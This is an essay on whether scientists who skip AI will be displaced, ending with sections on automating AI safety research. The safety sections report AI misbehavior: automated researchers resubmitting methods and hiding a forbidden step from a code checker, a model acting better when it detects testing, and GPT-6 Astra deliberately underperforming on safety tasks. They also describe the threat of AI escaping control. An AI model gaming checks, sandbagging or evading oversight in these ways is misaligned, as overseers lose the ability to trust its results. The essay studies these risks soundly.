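People now make two predictions about AI in science that are easy to confuse. One is an adoption claim, that scientists who use AI will displace those who do not. The other is a *displacement claim*, that AI will displace scientists, including those who use it. Scientists can respond to the adoption claim by learning to use AI, but that will not protect them if the displacement claim is right.

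In January 2026 Kevin Weil, then vice president of science at OpenAI, predicted that 2026 "will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering", when programmers who didn't use AI had begun to fall behind. According to The Decoder, he said that within a year, scientists who weren't using AI heavily would be "missing an opportunity to increase the quality and pace" of their thinking. That penalty is far milder than losing a job, and the claim can't be judged until January 2027. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a young researcher at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, put the threat more strongly in Sokol's *The Last Astronomers* (2026), a feature in the journal Science. He compared AI to a wave and said that if you don't surf it, "it feels like you're gonna get drowned by it".

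Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, made the displacement claim on a slide in March 2026: "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that he expected language models to surpass human intelligence within five years. His evidence was that the number of adjustable parameters in these models was growing roughly tenfold a year, but parameter count measures a model's size, not its skill at physics.

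Jared Kaplan, a former physicist who co-founded Anthropic, had already started a similar argument in January, in Wolchover's *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (2026). *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, asked whether Kaplan believed that AI would soon write papers as good as the top physicists' or was promoting Anthropic. The post argues that technology will not determine when AI replaces theorists.

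### The "death of astrophysics"

On June 9, 2026, TechRadar published *'AI tools could lead to nothing less than the death of astrophysics'* (Udinmwen, 2026), which said that researchers were predicting a bleak future for thousands of colleagues. The quoted words come from Sokol's feature, published five days earlier, but the headline left out two qualifications. Sokol wrote that many scientists feared the death of astrophysics "as a human endeavor" if AI tools spread to all parts of the scientific process.

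The phrase comes from a paper that David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, posted in February. The previous September, a guest speaker at the university had told an audience of mostly graduate students that nobody needed graduate students anymore, while an AI system generated papers on the screen behind him. One student told Hogg afterwards, "I'm not cattle."

Hogg (2026), in *Why do we do astrophysics?*, imagines a policy called "let-them-cook", under which language models would design, carry out and write up most research while people read and discussed the results. Hogg estimates that a model could finish a project about 100,000 times as fast as a human team, in minutes rather than months. American astronomers may already control enough computing power to run 10,000 copies at once, which gives

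100,000 × 10,000 = 1,000,000,000

times the output of one human team. Astrophysicists have a duty to check and cite relevant work, and they could not keep up with so much of it. They would stop doing research themselves, and Hogg thinks people become astrophysicists only by doing it. The policy would therefore lead to "the death of astrophysics, the end of astrophysics at universities".

One objection to this calculation, which Hogg raises himself, is that nobody has a billion good ideas for projects a year. He replies that models would still produce most of the papers, because every astrophysicist already has more ideas than time. But someone would have to pay for all those projects, and those that need new observations would still have to wait for a telescope.

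Hogg, who uses language models himself, also rejects a ban on them, because enforcing it would take too much policing and violate academic freedom. His paper is therefore a warning about the policy of adopting AI without limits, rather than a forecast. That makes it nearly the opposite of a claim that a field must adopt AI or become obsolete.

Other physicists expect the scientist's role to last. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who spoke after Schwartz and in a personal capacity, said asking questions is so far "100% our domain" because language models produce the consensus answer. But he and Schwartz both thought AI might learn to ask good questions within a decade, so this argument may not hold for a scientist's whole career.

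Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale, says in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) that "Human physics is not over". She expects some skills to become unnecessary, as reading German did for American physicists. She has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT, although her group has funding to experiment with AI agents. Her example shows that a senior physicist can still avoid chatbots, though a student looking for a first job might have less freedom to do so.

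The scientist Wouter Mol (2026) argues in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* that even if computers produced all the answers, society would still need people who could understand and check them and decide which questions matter. This is a good argument for continuing to train scientists, but it doesn't show how many would have jobs.

Trials from early 2026 gave mixed results. In an account that Anthropic published, Schwartz describes guiding Claude through a theoretical physics paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. The work took 110 drafts, and Schwartz needed expert knowledge to catch the model's mistakes. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics, asked the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity. She told Sokol that they "failed miserably". These trials are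 weak evidence about the models of December 2026, which have helped settle some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

### How much scientists use AI

Scientists have taken up AI quickly, but the largest studies of how they use it come from companies that sell it. Google and Google DeepMind ran one of these studies, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), with the research group MIT FutureTech, and 15 of the paper's 18 authors list one of the two companies as an affiliation. The study drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, data on more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed used some form of AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research.

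They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI output, and a shift toward safer questions. This happens when a technology makes one step of research easier and leaves the next unchanged. If a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month and AI raises the number proposed from 10 to 30, the backlog grows by 20 a month.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of its own customers, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a plan for researchers. All three authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and Liao is a paid contractor there. Reading accounted for 28% of the average scientist's research messages and writing for 27%, according to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). The 251 scientists who also answered a survey estimated that they worked about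 1.9 times as fast with AI, ranging from 1.35 times for administration to 2.83 times for writing research software. About 45% complained of the time they spent checking and correcting the output.

Those estimates are probably too high. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville said that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse (quoted from a Nature report in 许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). Everyone in the sample had signed up for an AI plan. The researchers sorted the messages with software and did not read them. This protected the scientists' privacy, but it meant that no person could check the sorting.

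Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), its main finding was that researchers use the model heavily where it already performs well, and not on the problems that scientists call hardest. If so, much of the current use does not ease what most limits research.

Daily use alone also doesn't meet the scoring rule, which requires dependence. Most scientists who use ChatGPT every day to summarize papers and polish paragraphs could do the same research without it. The adoption half of the claim looks likely to come true in many fields, but these studies don't show that it already has.

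### Do scientists who use AI get ahead?

The best evidence on whether scientists who don't adopt AI are penalized comes from university researchers Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. The updated version covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers had used AI. Its results mostly matched experts' labels for a sample of papers. It found 310,957 papers that had used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

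Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an expected 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for those who did not. They were also less likely to leave academia. That result is the most direct evidence on whether non-users lose their careers, but it was statistically weak.

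Scientists who adopted AI may have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with, or may have worked in subjects that were already growing. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they concede that they cannot fully establish that adopting AI caused it.

The way they sorted scientists could also create a gap. In their analysis of careers, a scientist counted as an AI user after publishing any paper that used AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. Suppose that AI has no effect on productivity and that every paper has a 1% chance of using it. A scientist with n papers then has a probability of

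1 − 0.99ⁿ

of counting as an AI user. That is about 5% for someone with 5 papers and 39% for someone with 50. In a population split evenly between these two types, the AI users would average 45 papers and the others 22.5. A twofold gap would appear although AI had done nothing. If Hao and colleagues sorted scientists this way when they compared output, some of the threefold gap may have the same origin. Early users of mainframes were likewise ahead of their colleagues before their universities had computers.

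Even if AI caused the whole gap, publishing less doesn't make a researcher obsolete. Journals published all the papers in the study, and more than 99% of them showed no sign of AI in the title or abstract. But the share that used AI was much higher in recent years, and the method misses uses that authors don't mention. Most of the data predate language models, so the study is better evidence about older kinds of machine learning than about chatbots and agents.

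Hao and colleagues also found that papers using AI covered a narrower range of topics. They converted each paper into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects, and measured the spread within batches of papers. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. The availability of data explained a good deal of the narrowing, since AI is easiest to use where there is plenty of data. Popularity and funding explained little of it.

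*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) links the use of AI to more novel papers as well as more citations. This seems to conflict with the finding that AI narrows the range of subjects studied, but both can be true. A hundred biologists might each apply a new method to proteins, so that every paper is novel, while nobody studies a certain group of worms. The narrowing may even help researchers who don't use AI, because they will face fewer competitors who use it in subjects with little data.

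### Desk work and laboratory work

AI's effect on a field depends on how much of the work it can speed up. If AI can help with a share s of a project's time and makes that part k times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The OpenAI respondents estimated k = 1.9, meaning that AI makes the work it is used for 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, a theorist who could use AI for 90% of a project would work 1.74 times as fast, and a laboratory biologist who could use it for only 30% would work 1.17 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the theorist's project would go ten times as fast but the biologist's only 1.43 times, because the cells would still need the same number of days to grow.

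Mathematics comes closest to the theorist's case, since a proof assistant can check a result without an experiment. Every field in the record with checkable output eventually adopted the technology in question, so mathematicians will probably come to depend on AI. Scientists in the OpenAI survey had similar expectations. When asked about a discovery that would take ten years without AI, 31% of those in mathematics and statistics thought AI could cut the time to under three years, compared with 10% in engineering. But no field in the record suffered the predicted penalty, so even being confident that mathematicians will adopt AI would not settle what will happen to them.

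For laboratory biology, the closest precedent is drug discovery, where screening far more compounds produced few extra medicines. An AI system that proposes ten times as many drug targets could also produce few, because researchers would still have to test the targets. Biologists will still find AI useful for writing analysis programs, but those who wait two years to adopt it may lose little if experiments limit the speed of their work. This would change if robots could run the experiments too. Hao and colleagues mention automated laboratories in which ChatGPT has already helped some chemists and materials scientists do more experiments.

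Astrophysicists both analyze existing data and build instruments to collect more. Alyssa Goodman, a colleague of Garraffo's, told Sokol that ChatGPT had solved in a few minutes a data-fitting problem that had blocked her group for years. Astronomers can check such a fit against the data, and huge public archives give AI plenty of data to analyze. Building instruments and making new observations take much longer. A claim that astrophysicists must adopt AI or become obsolete could therefore come true for those who analyze archives but not for those who build telescopes.

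### Is AI a different kind of tool?

Three differences between AI and the older technologies might justify setting the record aside.

AI is more general than some earlier technologies. Combinatorial chemistry sped up only one step of drug discovery, whereas a language model can help researchers read the literature, write programs, and draft and review papers, so it could ease several bottlenecks in turn. But digital computers were general too, and most of the claims in the record concern computers or their data.

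AI also improves within months. Schwartz wrote that Claude could not have managed the physics project three months earlier. At that speed, a prediction that would once have taken 30 years to come true might come true within ten. But rapid improvement makes early users' skills obsolete sooner, as language researchers found.

The most important difference is that AI may do the research itself. With every technology in the record, a person still chose the question and judged the answer. If AI could do both, the eleven cases would provide no base rate, because they concern people who failed to adopt a tool, not people replaced by one. Weather forecasters and radiologists are better precedents. Both kept their jobs partly because machines could do only some of their work, and an AI system that could do the rest would remove that protection.

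Scientists may not be able to compete with such a system by adopting AI either. Mol points out that companies restrict access to their strongest models and can run a thousand agents in parallel, which academics can't afford to do. University researchers who use AI every day would then be nearly as likely to become obsolete as those who never use it.

These arguments justify a higher estimate than the record's 8% for an adoption claim that comes fully true, though nobody can calculate how much higher. For example, someone might think it equally likely that the record applies to AI and that it doesn't, and put the chance at 40% if it doesn't. The combined estimate would be

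0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 40% = 24%

### When it pays to adopt

A scientist doesn't need to know whether an adoption claim is true to decide what to do about it. Let p be the chance that the claim is right, L the loss from holding out if it is right, and C the cost of adopting if it is wrong. Holding out has an expected loss of pL, and adopting has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. Adopting is therefore better if

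pL > (1 − p)C

which is the same as p > C / (L + C).

Suppose a biologist is considering rebuilding a laboratory's work around AI agents. Not adopting them would set the biologist's career back 36 months if the claim is right, and adopting them would waste 12 months if it is wrong. These numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. The biologist should adopt the agents if p, the probability that the claim is right, is above 12/(12 + 36), or 25%. The record's 8% is well below that threshold, and the 24% estimate is just below it.

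The drawbacks counted in C also include skills that nobody learned because AI did the work. The astrophysics blog ergosphere describes a student who "shipped a product, but he didn't learn a trade". This drawback is greater for students than for professors, who already have the skills to check the output.

The biologist can also try AI on a small part of the work first. Suppose that a trial takes a week, or about 0.25 months. If the claim is right, the trial reveals this 80% of the time, and the biologist adopts AI in time to avoid the loss. If the claim is wrong, the trial is misleadingly encouraging 10% of the time, and the biologist wastes the 12 months. The expected loss is then

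0.25 + p × 0.2 × 36 + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 12

| Chance that the claim is right | Hold out | Adopt fully now | Try it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (the record) | 2.9 months | 11.0 months | 1.9 months |
| 24% (allowing for AI's differences) | 8.6 months | 9.1 months | 2.9 months |
| 46% (the most generous reading of the record) | 16.6 months | 6.5 months | 4.2 months |

With these numbers, the trial is the best choice whenever p is between about 5% and 59%, so people who disagree strongly about the future of AI can still agree on what to do this month. The rule doesn't help with the displacement claim, because adopting AI would not prevent the loss.

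Trying AI has also become cheap. In July 2026, OpenAI announced free access for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). Mol warns, however, that AI companies can raise their prices at any time, so a free trial is a poor guide to the cost of depending on AI for years.

People judge their own productivity badly, so a trial of AI needs measurements. The biologist could list 20 similar tasks, toss a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and record the total time each takes, including checking and correcting. A disappointing result would be out of date within months, so the biologist should repeat the test when much better models appear. Until the results are clear, the laboratory should keep the people and methods it would need if the trial failed. Many drug companies did not do this with their natural-product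 programs.

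## Claims about AI in AI safety research

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Unlike the cells a biologist studies, these systems will be different in two years, and AI may have done much of the work of building the new ones. People who want to automate safety research argue that the field therefore cannot wait to adopt AI.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out this argument in two essays in 2025. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems do research that makes AI more capable, and the improved systems do that research faster. In the other, AI systems help people make AI safe, which lets people safely use more capable systems in the next round. He argues that if companies automate capability research while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, safety will fall behind. In that case, he thinks "we're likely headed for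 disaster" if safety turns out to be hard and nobody slows the development of more capable AI.

Carlsmith's remedy is *automated alignment research*, in which AI systems do most of the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He wants to build an AI that can safely do this research at least as well as the best human experts. He expects this to be much easier than building a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and thinks the automated researchers could then help build one.

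*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes using AI to speed up safety research as AI companies' main strategy for alignment. frmsaul writes that companies can measure and train AI's skill at capability research with many scored tasks, while safety research has only a few specialized benchmarks. He or she wants safety researchers to build a large benchmark so that AI improves at their work "just as quickly" as at capability research.

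Automating alignment research may not be enough to keep it in step with capability research. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automation will speed up capability research much more, because capability is easier to score. On one benchmark of real programming problems, the best score rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Honesty is harder to score, because an AI that recognizes a test may behave better during it. In about 1% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, mentioned that it was being tested, but measurements of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%.

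Suppose, as an invented example, that AI could instantly do 90% of the work in capability research but only 60% in alignment research. By the speed-up formula in the previous section, capability research would become 10 times as fast and alignment research only 2.5 times as fast. Safety researchers would then fall behind capability researchers even though they adopted AI wherever they could.

Carlsmith accepts that some alignment research is harder to evaluate than capabilities research, but expects the gap between the two to be smaller than this suggests. Capabilities researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret results, and AI systems that cheat on coding tests slow them down, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve many of the same problems.

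If automation succeeds, people will have to decide when to stop doing the research themselves. In *When do alignment researchers retire?*, Taylor (2024) asked LessWrong readers when human involvement would stop being useful. Seth Herd replied that some people would probably do technical work for a few more years after AI reached roughly human level, and that their work would matter most as AI passed through that level. Ryan Greenblatt thought people might spend tens or hundreds of years working out what should happen with the future.

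### An experiment with ten failures

The best evidence that AI can already do some of this research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner built the automated researchers with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three are affiliated with Anthropic.

They chose ten known failures and assigned five automated researchers to each. Other AI agents first surveyed the literature. Each automated researcher then proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small language model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where the other four could see it. The automated researchers repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

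The automated researchers could not train the model on the benchmarks' own questions or on answers from Claude or any stronger model. The scoring program also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

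A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score was the geometric mean of its results on them. Because the geometric mean multiplies the results together, a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. This discouraged the automated researchers from working on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

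| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States a known falsehood under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
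| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an automated test in which an AI tries to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation. But when the automated researchers worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

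Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much more capable model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for a slightly weaker model that used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet was working to raise the Opus version's score on Petri, the same test used for the comparison, so the result doesn't show that the two versions were about equally safe in general.

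### How the automated researchers compared with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all the human proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

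People also had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the automated researchers tried about 150 methods for each failure. Some of those methods will have scored well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The first version of their paper had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), and the later version describes the human methods as "one-shot".

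The automated researchers' main advantage was testing many ideas cheaply. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for training, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 30 runs that began with one of the human proposals did about as well as 30 in which the AI chose its own direction. But every run drew on papers that people had written. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique, and in a small test, leaving out the literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. The results therefore show that the AI didn't need an experienced researcher to choose among known ideas, but not that it could do without researchers' ideas altogether.

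Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the records of all 1,601 attempts by the automated researchers and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. In a few, it tried to hide a forbidden step from the program that checked its code. None of the 39 became a reported result. The count excludes any cheating that Opus 4.8 missed.

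An earlier experiment, which Anthropic described in April 2026, is a reason for caution. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to use a weak AI model to train a stronger one. The Decoder reported that they beat the human researchers on the task, but that the improvement disappeared when Anthropic tried their method in production.

### Where the output can be checked

All ten failures had benchmarks before the experiment began, but much of safety research has no comparable benchmarks. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the field's work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work on particular AI systems.

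Empirical research means designing and running experiments with a given aim, such as finding out which training method most reduces deception. Its results can often be checked, and Cotton-Barratt expects AI to automate it first. It requires nearly the same skills as capability research, so AI should become able to automate both at about the same time, even if nobody makes a special effort.

Conceptual research is about what researchers should aim for and how they could measure it. Carlsmith includes benchmark design, because there is no reliable way to tell whether a new benchmark measures the right thing. He compares conceptual research to philosophy and political debate, where people can judge claims only by thinking and arguing, and often disagree.

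Direct work makes a particular AI system safer, for example by inspecting its training data or monitoring it during training. A benchmark can partly check the result, but the system may behave differently in use. Cotton-Barratt warns that people may be better at building aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. If so, training a system to maximize its alignment score could make it less safe than relying on people's best judgment.

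Chen and colleagues automated empirical research and some direct work, but people had already done the conceptual work of choosing the failures and building most of the tests. Judging by the record, these kinds of work will probably change at different speeds. Empirical alignment research resembles language research, which had shared benchmarks and quickly adopted neural networks. Conceptual research is closer to history and sociology, whose output is hard to check and which did not depend on the recommended technology as of 2026. Direct work is most like drug discovery, where a compound's success in a screen was weak evidence that it would help patients.

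Researchers disagree about which kind of work most limits the field's progress. Chen and colleagues say that the slow cycle of proposing a method, running the experiment and checking the result still holds progress back. Africa (2026) says in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly taking over technical execution, and that the main difficulty is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. If Africa is right, thousands of AI-run experiments could help safety research as little as huge compound libraries helped drug companies.

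### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could lead people to release a dangerous AI even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Developers have to combine many studies into one judgment about a system's safety before they release it. They can't fully test that judgment beforehand, because doing so would require releasing the system and seeing whether it causes harm.

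Companies train AI partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain in its research will tend to be those that human reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the AI under study that it is being tested.

Studies that each look sound can also all be misleading at once. Suppose ten studies suggest a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten mislead when it is false, the chance is at least one in twenty. Copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

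Human research has undetected errors too, and other sciences usually correct them through further work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through a medium called the aether, but they abandoned the idea after new experiments and then the theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety researchers may not be able to correct an error if it leads someone to release a dangerous system.

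Carlsmith takes the objection seriously but thinks automation can begin with research that experiments can check. Large numbers of automated empirical researchers could then test ways of evaluating conceptual work, including ways people haven't thought of. He also argues that people can do most of the conceptual work needed to reach this stage. This answers part of the objection, but someone still has to judge whether an evaluation method that works on known cases will work on a system unlike any before it.

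### What people might lose

Handing safety research over to AI could weaken people's ability to judge it. Carlsmith himself lists this as a concern, even for AI systems that behave as intended, because people who rely on them may understand less of what is going on. Lermen adds that people tend to stop checking an automated process once its first few results have been correct. Snellman saw the same danger when forecasters accepted the computer's guidance every day.

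The amount of output makes this worse. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers could together write about a trillion words or parts of words a day, while 1,000 people reading full time could read about 100 million, or one part in 10,000. Nobody needs to read every note a laboratory produces, but here AI would also have to choose and summarize what people read.

One reply is that automation would leave people more time for judgment. frmsaul expects people to focus on identifying threats, designing measures and interpreting surprising results, and Africa thinks senior researchers with good judgment will become more valuable. That seems plausible for people who already have good judgment. But junior researchers usually acquire it by running experiments, so if AI runs all the experiments, the field could later run short of senior researchers.

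### Should the field press for slower development instead?

Some people think safety researchers should not rely on AI at all until there is radical progress on alignment. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established safety organization, believed in early 2024 that even human researchers were not yet capable enough to solve alignment. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, which would probably require a long worldwide pause in AI development. Critics also worry that promising to automate safety research gives companies an excuse to keep developing AI.

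Carlsmith agrees that slowing down is extremely important, but doubts that governments and companies will agree to a long pause. He thinks it would be foolish to give up a source of labor as powerful as AI before seriously trying to use it. A shorter pause might achieve the most when AI can help a great deal with safety but cannot yet overpower people, because AI could then use the extra time for safety research.

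He concedes that a plan to race toward danger and stop at the last moment deserves suspicion, and that earlier pauses might make later ones easier to arrange. The two approaches are therefore compatible. The disagreement is mainly about whether AI can help much before it becomes dangerous, and whether a long pause is politically possible.

### How far the record applies

Carlsmith's claim has no date, so the scoring rule would give it until 2035. But the deadline that matters is when AI takes over most capability research, which safety researchers don't control. Lermen cites two forecasts of when this could happen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a 60% chance that AI research will need no human involvement by the end of that year. Both work for companies that would benefit if investors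 believed these predictions.

An outside deadline makes the predicted penalty more likely than it was in the older cases. Britain's Met Office could start computer forecasting ten years late because the atmosphere had not changed in the meantime, but safety methods developed for one generation of AI may not work on the next. The short deadline also leaves less time for adoption. That matters less for empirical research, where automation has already begun, so there the deadline raises the estimate above the record's 8% for whole claims. For conceptual research, the deadline could easily pass before anyone has learned to automate the work reliably.

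AI safety researchers study the same technology they would be adopting, and it may be untrustworthy. According to frmsaul, OpenAI recently revealed that its model GPT-6 Astra had deliberately underperformed on safety research tasks. Airflow software can be wrong, but it can't deliberately underperform, so safety researchers have more reason than aerodynamicists did to keep an independent way of checking results. This lowers the estimate, because it makes full adoption less likely and gives people who can work without AI a continuing role.

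Adopting AI too late could also have far worse consequences than a researcher's loss of standing. If a dangerous AI escaped human control, it would harm everyone, including the researchers who had adopted AI on time. The size of that harm doesn't make the claim more likely to be true, but under the decision rule in the previous section, it makes adoption worthwhile at a lower probability if adopting too early does little harm. However, trusting flawed automated research could lead to the same disaster, and if the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. The case for adopting AI now is therefore much stronger for experiments whose results people can check than for the final judgment that a system is safe.
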